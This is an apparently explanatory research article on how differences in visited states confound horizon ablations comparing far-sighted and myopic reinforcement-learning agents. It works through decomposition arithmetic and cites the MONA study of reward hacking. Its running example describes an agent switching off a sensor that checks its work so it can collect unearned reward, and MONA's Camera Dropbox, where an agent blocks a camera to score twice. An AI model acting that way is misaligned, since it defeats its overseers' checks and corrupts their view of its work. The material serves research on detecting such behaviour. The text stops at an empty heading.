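# State-visitation differences as a confound when far-sighted and myopic policies are compared

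## What a horizon ablation compares, and how visited states can mislead it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act in an environment and scoring the results. The agent may learn to take actions that bring no immediate benefit because they pay off later. This can be useful, as when a robot crosses an empty room to reach its charger, or harmful, as when an agent disables a sensor to collect undeserved reward afterwards. To test whether an agent has learned to act for a later payoff, researchers train a second agent that gives weight only to near-term reward and compare how the two behave. This comparison is called a *horizon ablation*. In machine learning, an ablation means removing one component of a system to see what changes.

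Agents with different horizons visit different states, both during training and during testing, and this confounds the comparison. A difference in behaviour may come from where each agent has been and what it can do there, rather than from anything it has learned about later payoffs. As of October 2026, no study appears to have applied the full set of available controls to a matched pair of agents, so most of the evidence on the confound is indirect.

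### States, rewards and horizons

At each time step the agent is in some *state*, the situation it faces, and picks an *action*. The environment answers with a *reward*, which is a number, and a new state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

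$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent stands at a fork. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives nothing for four steps and then 200, so its return is $200\gamma^4$. That return is 5.12 at $\gamma = 0.4$, so left is better, but it is 12.5 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 131.22 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so right is better. The best action changes with $\gamma$ even though the fork and its rewards stay the same. An agent that turns right is following a *delayed-payoff strategy*, a learned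 way of acting that gives up or ignores immediate reward because of the later reward it brings.

The same paper includes a variant in which the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, against the same 10 on the left. The right branch then has the higher discounted return only for $\gamma$ between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. A researcher who compared $\gamma = 0$ with $\gamma = 1$ would see both agents turn left and miss that an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ turns right, so the result of a horizon ablation can depend on which two horizons the researcher picks.

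The *horizon* is how far ahead reward counts. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) repeats the rule of thumb that the horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This gives about 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step for $\gamma = 0$.

### Where a policy spends its time

A policy also determines which states the agent gets to see. Its *state-visitation distribution* is the share of time it spends in each state when it runs. For a run of $T$ steps,

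$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Pr(S_t = s \mid \pi),$$

which is the probability of finding the agent in state $s$, averaged over all the steps.

Theoretical work often uses a discounted version, which multiplies the term for step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and rescales the result. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this version as close to actual visit counts but slightly "warped", because later visits count for less than earlier ones. The warping matters a good deal in a horizon ablation if each agent's visits are weighted by that agent's own discount factor. Two agents that follow the same path will then get different distributions, even though they spend the same share of time in each state. At $\gamma = 0$, all the weight falls on the starting state, whatever the agent does afterwards.

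Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, argue that describing agents by their actions can mislead, especially in stochastic environments, and propose comparing agents by the states they reach. In a horizon ablation, comparing visited states can mislead too, because two policies can visit very different states and still choose actions in the same way in the states they share.

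### The comparison and the inference it supports

A horizon ablation changes only the horizon and keeps the environment, reward signal, network and training procedure fixed. The *far-sighted policy* trains on reward summed over many future steps. The *myopic policy* trains only on immediate or near-term reward, with a discount factor of 0 in the extreme case. The *behavioural gap* is the difference in how often the two policies show the behaviour under study.

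*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses this design to study reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Both agents receive "exactly the same supervision", but only the ordinary one learns from rewards that arrive after the step in question. A theorem in the paper describes what each agent has an incentive to control. In the paper's sense, an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. When choosing an action, the ordinary agent has such an incentive over every later state and reward, while the myopically optimised agent has one only over the current state and the rewards attached to the current action.

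When the far-sighted policy shows a behaviour and the myopic policy does not, researchers want to infer that the far-sighted policy learned it from the delayed payoff, because the ablation removed only that payoff.

Unlike the theorem, which compares objectives, an experiment compares learners. A learner's objective affects its early choices, which affect the states it visits, and those states supply the data for everything it learns next. Changing the horizon therefore changes the learner's objective, early choices, visited states and later training data together.

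Changing the horizon can also change the reward signal and the policy's *competence*, meaning how well it can do what it was trained to do in a given state. In *Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026), the reward that language-model agents receive for an exploratory step contains a factor of $\gamma^2$. Lowering $\gamma$ throughout that system would shorten the horizon and also reduce the reward for exploring, so the two agents would no longer share a reward signal. As for competence, Samiei and colleagues found that simple grid-world agents did best with horizons of 16 to 32 steps when gathering scattered items, and of 128 steps in a four-room task with a large prize that expires. The far-sighted agent is sometimes the weaker learner. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) found that Atari scores fell severely once the discount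 factor rose much beyond 0.99, as the network began to overestimate the value of its states.

The inference also has a weakness on the myopic side. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. It uses the example of a button that gives a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that gives no weight to later reward should press it, but the essay lists ways in which such an agent might still refrain, for example because it is unsure which time step it is in. Farquhar and colleagues similarly caution that myopic optimisation removes the incentive for multi-step hacks that comes from reinforcement learning, but a model may still have the tendency from elsewhere. So a behaviour that both policies show could still be a delayed-payoff strategy.

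### The control room

Picture an agent that moves between a corridor and a control room. Routine work in the corridor pays a little at every step. The control room pays nothing on arrival, but some of the jobs there pay later. They involve a panel with ten buttons, one of which switches off a sensor that checks the agent's work. With the sensor off, the agent can later collect reward it has not earned. Researchers train a far-sighted and a myopic policy, run them both, and count how often each one switches off the sensor. The far-sighted policy does so much more often. (Camera Dropbox, one of the environments in *MONA*, is a real relative of this story: the agent can block a camera and then score twice.)

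At least three explanations fit that count.

(a) The far-sighted policy has learned a delayed-payoff strategy, which is the conclusion the ablation is meant to support. In training, reward rose after the sensor went off, so the policy now picks that button. Nothing in the myopic policy's objective favours the button.

(b) The far-sighted policy presses the wrong button more often only because it spends more time in the control room. Neither policy has learned anything about the sensor, and both are equally likely to press the wrong button when they are at the panel. But the far-sighted policy enters the control room for jobs with delayed rewards, while the myopic policy stays in the corridor, where rewards are immediate.

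(c) The myopic policy has seldom visited the control room, so training never shaped what it does at the panel, and it acts poorly or arbitrarily there. It may stand still or press one harmless button over and over. Its clean record then reflects a lack of *coverage*, which means the states an agent visited during training, the actions it tried in them, and how often.

More practice would not entirely remove the arbitrariness. With a discount factor of 0, the value of an action is only its immediate reward. If all ten buttons give the same immediate reward, even a perfectly trained myopic policy has no reason to prefer one, and its choice depends on how the algorithm breaks ties or on behavior carried over from the corridor. A myopic policy may therefore leave the sensor alone without having learned to do so.

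The explanation from time in the room can also overlap with the explanation from strategy. The far-sighted policy may enter the control room in order to reach the sensor. If so, the extra visits are the first step of its plan, and a researcher who subtracts them as a nuisance removes part of the effect the experiment was designed to detect. A count of button presses cannot show whether the policy enters for the sensor or for the honest jobs. A researcher could learn more by removing the sensor's later payoff, leaving the honest jobs in place, and seeing whether the visits continue.

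Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a difference in visits close to the control room example in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*. They trained agents with three discount factors to play a cooking game with an unfamiliar partner, and counted how often each agent visited a lower room where it could watch the partner. Watching earns nothing at that moment but helps the agent cooperate later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent quickly settled into a poor routine and did not explore, even though the training added a reward for identifying the partner. At 0.99 it explored and did best. At 0.999 it kept exploring, but training became unstable.

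François-Lavet and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a lower discount factor reduces exploration and can leave parts of the state space undiscovered, but their evidence was game scores, not visit counts. A preliminary test in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) measured coverage in a five-room grid of 109 states. Exploration was slower or covered less of the grid at discount factors of 0.8 or less, and also at 0.999. The method trains agents to visit many states rather than to earn task reward, so the result applies only loosely to ordinary agents. These results make it reasonable to expect a strongly myopic policy to visit less of its environment, but they do not support a rule that a longer horizon always means wider exploration.

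### What training visits and test visits each decide

State visitation matters at two separate moments, and a remedy for one does nothing for the other.

What an agent learns during training depends on the states it visits. Roy notes that methods which learn from experience improve their estimates mainly for the states the agent visits most. This saves effort on states that never come up, but leaves the estimates for those states poor. The proof that Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind, finds the best policy requires every state-action pair to keep receiving updates. When a myopic agent stops entering the control room, this condition fails in the place the researchers care about.

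The narrowing can also begin late, after an agent has become good at its task. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) describes agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns mostly from the current policy's recent behaviour. Once such an agent has found the best route, it trains almost exclusively on the states along that route. The agents did nearly perfectly on their training tasks but not reliably on versions with a new background colour. Agents that began each episode with some random moves handled the new colours significantly better. The paper tentatively attributes this improvement to the extra variety of states, an explanation the experiment suggests but does not prove.

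A policy can fail in unfamiliar states even when they look ordinary. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) started simulated robots from the middle of successful runs by other, independently trained agents and found unexpectedly high failure rates. Success was possible from those states, since another agent had gone on from them to earn a high reward.

A researcher can partly check coverage. In their coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both agents had tried multi-step hacks during training and that only the ordinary agent learned them. This rules out the simplest version of the unfamiliarity explanation, in which the myopic agent never encountered the behaviour. It doesn't establish that both agents encountered it equally often, which matters when learning depends on repetition.

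During evaluation, the policy is no longer learning, and researchers observe its behavior only in the states it visits. A thousand test runs of a policy that never leaves the corridor can't show what it would do at the panel. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) uses a coefficient to measure the mismatch between two distributions over states, which is finite only if the reference distribution gives some weight to every state the other one reaches. If the far-sighted policy enters the room and the myopic policy never does, the coefficient is infinite when the myopic policy's distribution is the reference, and more test runs of the same kind would not reduce it.

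Suppose the researchers place both policies in front of the panel. The policies no longer differ in how much time they spend there, so neither accumulates more accidental presses for that reason. But the myopic policy still has the habits it learned in training, so a gap at the panel could mean that the far-sighted policy learned a strategy or that the myopic policy lacked practice. Suppose instead that the researchers give both agents the same training experience, including plenty of time in the control room, and then let each policy run freely. Training coverage is now equal, but the policies may still go to different places during the test, so the raw count of button presses will again combine how often each policy is at the panel with what it does there.

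## Theory: splitting a behavioural gap into where the policies are and what they do there

One policy can press a button more often than another because it spends more time near the button or because it is more likely to press it when nearby. Demographers and economists faced the same problem long before reinforcement learning existed. For example, one town can have a higher death rate than another because more of its residents are old or because people of the same age die more often there. The same arithmetic separates the two effects in both cases.

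### The rate of a behaviour as a weighted sum

Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $b_\pi(s)$ be the rate at which it shows the behaviour while in that state. If the behaviour is a single action, such as pressing one button, $b_\pi(s)$ is just the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of that action. The overall rate is then

$$B_\pi = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, b_\pi(s).$$

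This is the law of total probability, and it holds however the policy was trained, provided that $s$ contains everything the policy depends on. A policy with memory depends on its whole history, so histories must replace states in the sum. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines visitation for both states and histories, and points out that each history can occur at only one time step. Two policies will therefore have far fewer histories in common than states.

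Write $F$ for the far-sighted policy and $M$ for the myopic one. The behavioural gap is $B_F - B_M$. To split it, take a hybrid rate that mixes the two policies, $\sum_s d_F(s)\, b_M(s)$, which combines the far-sighted policy's states with the myopic policy's choices. Subtracting and adding this quantity gives

$$B_F - B_M = \underbrace{\sum_s \big(d_F(s) - d_M(s)\big)\, b_M(s)}_{\text{state-mix part}} + \underbrace{\sum_s d_F(s)\,\big(b_F(s) - b_M(s)\big)}_{\text{per-state part}}.$$

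The *state-mix part* comes from the policies being in different states, and the *per-state part* from their choosing differently in the same state. The opposite hybrid, with the myopic policy's states and the far-sighted policy's choices, works equally well:

$$B_F - B_M = \underbrace{\sum_s \big(d_F(s) - d_M(s)\big)\, b_F(s)}_{\text{state-mix part}} + \underbrace{\sum_s d_M(s)\,\big(b_F(s) - b_M(s)\big)}_{\text{per-state part}}.$$

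Both equations are exact and are instances of the product rule for finite differences, as Frank (2026) shows in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*. The change in a product $bx$ equals $b\,\Delta x + x'\,\Delta b$, where $x'$ is the new value of $x$. One factor has to take its old value and the other its new one, but the algebra does not determine which.

Running one policy generally does not give a hybrid rate. A policy's choices affect which states come next, so the myopic policy, run on its own, would leave the states that the far-sighted policy visits. To measure $\sum_s d_F(s)\, b_M(s)$, a researcher has to run the far-sighted policy and record what the myopic policy would have done at each state. *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (Mambelli, Bongers and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related mismatch. Some training algorithms score a policy on the states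 that another policy visited, and this score generally does not match the return the policy would get when deployed.

### Where the split comes from

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the method to Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 published a way of dividing the difference between two rates into two parts. One part came from differences in the make-up of the two populations, such as their ages, and the other from differences in the rates within each category. Two economists who didn't know of her work later arrived at a similar split using regressions. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, used it to estimate discrimination against women, and Blinder (1973), in *Wage Discrimination*, applied it to wage differences by race as well as sex. Many recent papers call the method the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

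Oaxaca and Sierminska dislike the merged name because the methods coincide only under narrow conditions. The outcome must be binary, the explanatory variables must be categorical, and the economists' version must use ordinary linear regression. A simple horizon ablation meets the first two conditions, because at each step the agent either presses the button or does not, and its location is one of a set of distinct places. A researcher can therefore do the whole calculation from counts, without fitting a regression.

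### The control room in numbers

The following figures are invented. The far-sighted policy spends 40% of its time in the control room and presses the sensor button in 50% of those moments. The myopic policy spends 5% of its time there and presses the button in 10% of those moments. The corridor has no panel, so $b(s)$ is zero there for both. The overall rates are

$$B_F = 0.40 \times 0.50 = 20\%, \qquad B_M = 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%,$$

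and the gap is 19.5 percentage points.

With the myopic policy's choices as weights, the state-mix part is $(0.40 - 0.05) \times 0.10 = 3.5$ points and the per-state part is $0.40 \times (0.50 - 0.10) = 16$ points, so different choices at the panel account for most of the gap. With the same data but the far-sighted policy's choices as weights, the state-mix part is $0.35 \times 0.50 = 17.5$ points and the per-state part is $0.05 \times 0.40 = 2$ points, so nearly 90% of the gap comes from differences in time spent in the room.

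The order matters because the two differences multiply each other. If the myopic policy kept its own choices but spent as much time in the room as the far-sighted policy, its rate would rise by 3.5 points. If it kept its own visits but pressed as readily as the far-sighted policy, its rate would rise by 2 points. The remaining 14 points of the gap, $0.35 \times 0.40$, appear only when both changes occur together. Weighting the difference in visits by the myopic policy's choices puts them in the per-state part, and weighting it by the far-sighted policy's choices puts them in the state-mix part.

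Kitagawa's three-component version reports the joint portion separately, which here gives 3.5 points for state mix, 2 for per-state behaviour and 14 for the joint portion. Her two-component version splits the joint portion evenly by using averages as weights. The two policies' average pressing rate in the room is 30% and their average share of time there is 22.5%, so the state-mix part is 10.5 points and the per-state part is 9. This even split is no more correct than assigning the whole joint portion to either part.

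### When the order reverses the conclusion

The choice of order can change the sign of a part as well as its size. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared deaths in hospital among male and female intensive-care patients, using 139 subsets of one dataset. They split the difference into a part due to the patients' condition on admission and a part due to how that condition translated into death. Switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with a linear model and in 76 with a pretrained transformer. Only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level, so many of these reversals could be noise. But they also show theoretically that reversals can occur even with large samples and a well-specified model.

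The control room example cannot produce a reversal because only one place has a button. Adding a hypothetical storeroom with a second switch for the same sensor makes a reversal possible. The far-sighted policy spends 10% of its time there and never touches the switch. The myopic policy spends 30% of its time there and presses the switch in 20% of those moments. The overall pressing rates are now 20% for the far-sighted policy and 6.5% for the myopic one, a gap of 13.5 points. With the myopic policy's choices as weights, the state-mix part is −0.5 points and the per-state part is 14 points. With the far-sighted policy's choices, the state-mix part is 17.5 points and the per-state part is −4 points. The choice of weights therefore determines whether a researcher would report that the far-sighted policy presses more or less readily in the same places.

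Each policy is more likely than the other to press in one of the two rooms, so the answer depends on which room gets more weight. Quintero and colleagues advise always reporting both orders and warn that averaging two results of opposite sign hides the disagreement. It also helps to list what each room contributes, much as econometricians commonly divide each part further among individual variables, a practice that *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes. The list would show a difference of +40 points in the control room and −20 in the storeroom, and neither figure depends on the weighting.

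Another option is to weight both policies' choices by a distribution that belongs to neither. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction models. One of their models predicts whether people have a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The drop could come from Maryland having different kinds of people, or from similar people having different chances of employment. To compare like with like, they build a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to the kinds of people common in both states:

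$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\, q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two original distributions. They measure the change in the relationship between people and outcomes on this distribution, and attribute the rest of the drop to the moves from $p$ to $s$ and from $s$ to $q$.

For the original control-room figures, without the storeroom, the formula gives the room about 10.8% of the weight. The per-state part is then about 4.3 points, and the two state-mix terms total 15.2 points.

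| How the 19.5-point gap is split (invented figures) | State-mix part | Per-state part |
|---|---|---|
| State mix weighted by the myopic policy's choices | 3.5 | 16 |
| State mix weighted by the far-sighted policy's choices | 17.5 | 2 |
| Kitagawa's averages | 10.5 | 9 |
| Shared distribution of Cai and colleagues | 15.2 | 4.3 |

Cai and colleagues found that the exact choice of shared distribution made little difference to the qualitative conclusions in their applications. This gives some reassurance about which shared distribution to use, but not about using either policy's own distribution instead.

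*Shared-state evaluation*, which puts both policies in one common set of states, is a form of standardisation, an older demographic term for comparing two groups on one common population. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* distinguishes standardisation from decomposition, which adds up contributions to a gap. Shared-state evaluation addresses a narrower question than decomposition does, but it avoids having to decide how to allocate the 14 points.

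### Random pressing also gives ten per cent

The per-state part is not necessarily the strategy, nor is the state-mix part necessarily a nuisance. At the panel, the myopic policy presses the sensor button 10% of the time. The panel has ten buttons, so an agent that had learned nothing about it and pressed one at random would have the same rate.

Suppose that in a fraction $k$ of its moments at the panel the myopic policy acts on something it has learned, and then presses the sensor button with probability $p$. The rest of the time it presses at random. Its rate is

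$$b_M = k\,p + (1-k)\,\tfrac{1}{10}.$$

A rate of 10% fits two cases equally well: $k = 0$, an agent with no competence at the panel, and $k = 1$ with $p = 0.1$, a practised agent with no preference among the buttons. The rate does suggest that the myopic policy has not learned to avoid the button, since an agent that avoided it would have a rate below 10%.

So the 40-point difference at the panel may come from the myopic policy's lack of practice there. To separate lack of competence from lack of motive, a researcher needs a task at the panel that both policies have reason to do well, which for the myopic policy means one with an immediate reward. The honest jobs in the example are rewarded later, so the myopic policy's failure at them would be weak evidence that it can't do them.

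If a single trained network instead presses the same button every time, its rate at the panel is either 0% or 100%. The 10% figure is then only an average over many training runs with different random seeds, and comparing one far-sighted network with one myopic network could give almost any result.

### When one policy stays away

Both versions of the split need $b_F(s)$ and $b_M(s)$ for the same states, so they depend on *overlap*, the extent to which both policies visit the same states. If only one policy visits a state, one of these numbers is missing. Cai and colleagues make the same point about prediction models, whose error on some kind of case is well defined in a given population only if such cases occur there.

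Suppose the myopic policy never enters the control room, so the rates are now 20% for the far-sighted policy and 0% for the myopic one. Weighting by the far-sighted policy's choices still gives an answer, because it uses the myopic policy's choices only in states that policy visits. The state-mix part is 20 points and the per-state part is zero. The zero is an artefact, because the per-state part multiplies the difference at the panel by the time the myopic policy spends there. That time is zero, so the per-state part would be zero whatever the myopic policy would have done at the panel.

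Weighting by the myopic policy's choices requires the value of $b_M$ in the room, and the runs contain no information about it. Since $b_M$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the per-state part, $0.40 \times (0.50 - b_M)$, could be anywhere from +20 to −20 points. Narrowing that range requires either an assumption or placing the myopic policy in the room.

Thin overlap causes a milder form of the same problem. In 1,000 test steps with the original figures, the far-sighted policy spends about 400 steps in the room. The myopic policy spends about 50 there and presses about five times. If those steps were independent, the standard error on the myopic policy's 10% press rate would be roughly 4 percentage points. Consecutive steps in a run are usually similar, so the real uncertainty is larger. The order that weights by the myopic policy's choices then applies this imprecise estimate to the 40% of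 time that the far-sighted policy spends in the room.

The overlap between the policies depends on how finely the researcher describes the states. The policies overlap if "in the control room" is one state, but they may share no states if every camera image is its own state. A coarse description, however, hides differences in where the policies are within a state. Suppose the far-sighted policy stands at the panel for 80% of its time in the room, and the myopic policy for only 16%, because it mostly stays by the door. If both press the sensor button in 62.5% of their moments at the panel, their rates in the room are 50% and 10%, as before. But when the panel is treated as its own state, the policies behave identically there, and the entire gap belongs to the state-mix part.

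Cai and colleagues allow for this choice by letting the analyst replace the full description of a case with any set of features. To find the overlap, they train a classifier to predict which of the two distributions an example came from. Where the classifier is confident, the distributions overlap little. For two policies, the equivalent classifier predicts from a state which policy reached it.

### One weighting for both policies

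So far $d_\pi$ has meant the plain share of steps. Written out, the discounted version is

$$d_\pi^\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(S_t = s \mid \pi),$$

and a worked case shows how far an agent's own discount factor can distort the result. Take a single policy that enters the control room at step 20 and never leaves. Over a long run it spends almost all its time there. Its discounted share of time in the room is $\gamma^{20}$, which is 82% at $\gamma = 0.99$, 12% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and zero at $\gamma = 0$.

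A myopic policy with a short horizon does little better than one with $\gamma = 0$. In *On the Value of Myopic Behavior in Policy Reuse*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023) set the discount factor to $\gamma = \epsilon^{1/h}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small weight, so that rewards after $h$ steps count for almost nothing. For a ten-step horizon and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this gives $\gamma \approx 0.63$. The policy that moves into the room at step 20 would then have a discounted share there of 0.01%.

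A standard bound makes the problem at $\gamma = 0$ plain. *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) states it as

$$\lVert d_\pi^\gamma - d_{\pi'}^\gamma \rVert_1 \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(\pi, \pi'),$$

where the left side adds up the differences between the two visitation distributions, and $D_{TV}$ is the average difference between the policies' action probabilities in the states that $\pi$ visits. At $\gamma = 0$ the right side is zero, so the state-mix part vanishes for any two policies that start in the same place. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 198. Since the left side can never exceed 2, the bound is uninformative once the policies' choices differ by about 1% on average. A small difference in choices, such as which door to take, may then go with a very large difference in visits.

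Both policies therefore need the same weighting, and the myopic policy's own discount factor is a poor choice. The simplest choice is the share of steps spent in each state over runs of equal length. Another is a common discount factor close to 1. Mambelli and colleagues show that, in a finite environment where visits settle into a steady pattern, the discounted distribution approaches the long-run one as $\gamma$ approaches 1. How close it comes depends on whether the pattern settles well within the horizon. If episodes differ in length, the researcher also has to decide whether to count presses per step or per episode, because a policy with longer episodes can press more per episode at the same rate per step.

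### Whose states count in a difference in return

The same question, whose states to use as weights, arises when researchers compare returns instead of behaviour. The usual tool is the *performance difference lemma*, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the *advantage* $A^M(s,a)$, which is how much the expected return changes if the agent takes action $a$ once in state $s$ and then follows the myopic policy, compared with following the myopic policy from the start. If $V^\pi(s_0)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the starting state, the lemma reads

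$$V^F(s_0) - V^M(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_F^\gamma,\; a \sim \pi_F}\big[A^M(s,a)\big].$$

In the proof, the expected advantage at each step under the far-sighted policy equals the reward plus $\gamma V^M$ at the next state, minus $V^M$ at the current one. Discounting and summing these terms cancels the intermediate values, leaving the far-sighted policy's return minus $V^M(s_0)$. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the full derivation, and the note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives a version for runs of fixed length with no discounting.

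The lemma weights states by the far-sighted policy's visits because it measures that policy's gain. A state that the far-sighted policy never visits contributes nothing, even if that policy would do much better there than the myopic one. Swapping the policies and reversing the sign gives an equally valid equation weighted by the myopic policy's visits, as with the two orders of the behavioural split. Both sides of the equation must use the same discount factor and reward. With $\gamma = 0$, the comparison covers only the first step.

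The lemma expresses the whole gap through differences in choices and, unlike the behavioural split, has no state-mix part. This is because an action's advantage includes everything that follows from it, such as the reward collected in a valuable room it leads to.

*Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) states a version of the lemma for undiscounted long-run average reward, which can be applied to the button itself. If each press of the sensor button earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward is the rate of pressing. The invented example can be extended to include movement between the corridor and the room. At each step in the corridor, the far-sighted policy enters the room with probability 0.38 and the myopic policy with probability 0.03. Once inside, either policy returns to the corridor with probability 0.57 per step. In the long run, the far-sighted policy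 spends 40% of its time in the room and the myopic policy 5%, as before.

For an agent that presses as the myopic policy does, being in the room instead of the corridor is worth one sixth of an extra press in the long run. The choices made in the corridor then contribute

$$0.60 \times (0.38 - 0.03) \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 3.5 \text{ points},$$

and the choices made at the panel contribute $0.40 \times 0.40 = 16$ points. These are the state-mix and per-state parts from before. With the myopic policy's states as weights, the same calculation gives 17.5 and 2.

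With long-run shares, the state-mix part always equals the contribution of the policies' different choices about where to go. The apparent difference in circumstances at the panel therefore comes from the policies' different decisions at the door.

### Confounder or mediator

In the strict sense, a *confounder* is a common cause of the variable a researcher changes and the outcome, while a *mediator* is a variable through which that change affects the outcome. State visitation is a mediator in a horizon ablation, because the researcher sets the horizon and the horizon affects which states the policy visits. With enough training runs, the 19.5 points are a sound estimate of how lengthening the horizon affects the rate of pressing in this environment, without any adjustment for visits.

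Differences in state visitation threaten only the further inference that the behavioural gap reflects a delayed-payoff strategy. They can be called a confound in that looser sense, but the term suggests removing the influence of visitation altogether, a remedy better suited to a common cause than to a mediator like visitation.

Judea Pearl's distinction between direct and indirect effects fits the example closely. Changing only the policy while holding the state fixed gives what he calls a controlled direct effect, which is 40 points at the panel. The natural direct effect is 2 points, found by keeping the myopic policy's visits but switching to the far-sighted policy's choices at the panel. The natural indirect effect is 3.5 points, found by keeping the myopic policy's choices at the panel but switching to the far-sighted policy's visits. Together the natural effects account for 5.5 points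 of the 19.5-point gap. The other 14 points appear only when both visits and choices change, so they belong to neither effect.

Frank stresses that the split behind these labels only describes a change, and that a causal reading requires further assumptions. Here the assumption is that a policy would make the same choices in a state if it visited that state more or less often. This is reasonable during a test, because the policy no longer learns, provided the state includes everything the policy reacts to. It fails during training, because more visits to the room would change what the agent does there. Even the 40 points at the panel can therefore include an indirect effect of the horizon, through how much the agent practised there during training.

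There are still good reasons to remove visitation differences. The claim under test is usually about what the policy does with a given opportunity, and extra visits made to do the honest jobs are not evidence about that. Visits also depend on the layout of the test environment. A policy that rarely reaches the panel in the laboratory may reach it often in use, perhaps because a user sends it there, and its choices at the panel would then matter more than how often it visited during testing.

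In the opposing case, already raised for the control room, the extra visits are part of the strategy. In an extreme version, any agent at the panel presses the sensor button half the time, whatever its horizon, and the far-sighted policy enters the room because doing so tends to lead to the delayed payoff. The per-state difference at the panel is then zero, so a researcher who removes the difference in visits will conclude that there is no strategy, even though the delayed payoff explains the whole gap. Labour economists have the same dispute about occupation. Comparing men and women in the same job shrinks the wage gap, but if discrimination affected who got which job, the comparison removes part of the discrimination it was meant to measure.

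Whether an ablation should remove differences in visits depends on where the decision of interest lies, so neither side is right about every ablation. To learn how a policy would act if someone put it in front of the panel, a researcher should remove those differences. To test whether the policy plans to reach the sensor, the researcher has to start the comparison earlier, with both policies in the corridor by the door, and count visits to the room as an outcome. To learn why a policy enters, the researcher still has to repeat the test with the sensor's later payoff removed.

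## Experiments that vary the horizon

Some agents have a complete description of their environment and can compute a policy without visiting any states, but most must learn from the states they visit. If a horizon ablation on agents with a complete description shows a behavioural gap, the cause can't be that the myopic policy had too little practice in the states that matter. For agents that learn from experience, an ablation can't rule out this explanation without further checks.

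### A prize at the end of a path

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, varied the discount factor of AIμ, a theoretical agent that has the true environment as its model and picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move one step along a path that gave no reward until the sixth step, which gave 1,000. They ran the agent for 200 steps at each discount factor from 0.1 to 1, in increments of 0.1.

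At discount factors up to 0.4, the agent always took the 4 and collected 792 in total. From 0.6 upwards it always walked to the prize and collected 33,000.

Poor exploration cannot explain this gap, because the agent had information about the prize at every discount factor. The myopic agent never left the start, while the far-sighted agent spent five sixths of its time further along the path. This difference in visits comes entirely from what each agent chose at the start, so adjusting for it would also remove the difference between their strategies.

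The result also depends on which states a researcher uses to compare the two policies. One step from the prize, the agent with a discount factor of 0.1 would choose 1,000 over 4, just as the far-sighted agent would. Two steps away, the prize would be worth 100 to it, still far more than the 4.4 or so that it assigns to collecting 4 forever. A test confined to the end of the path would therefore find no difference between the two policies.

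At a discount factor of 0.5 the agent switched erratically between the two options. The prize is clearly better by exact calculation. It is worth at least $1000 \times 0.5^6 \approx 16$ at the start, compared with 8 for taking the 4 at every step. But the agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of working through all of them. Lamont and colleagues think the search probably struggled because the options' discounted values were similar. So even an agent that knows its environment can lack competence if its planning is approximate.

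### Camera Dropbox

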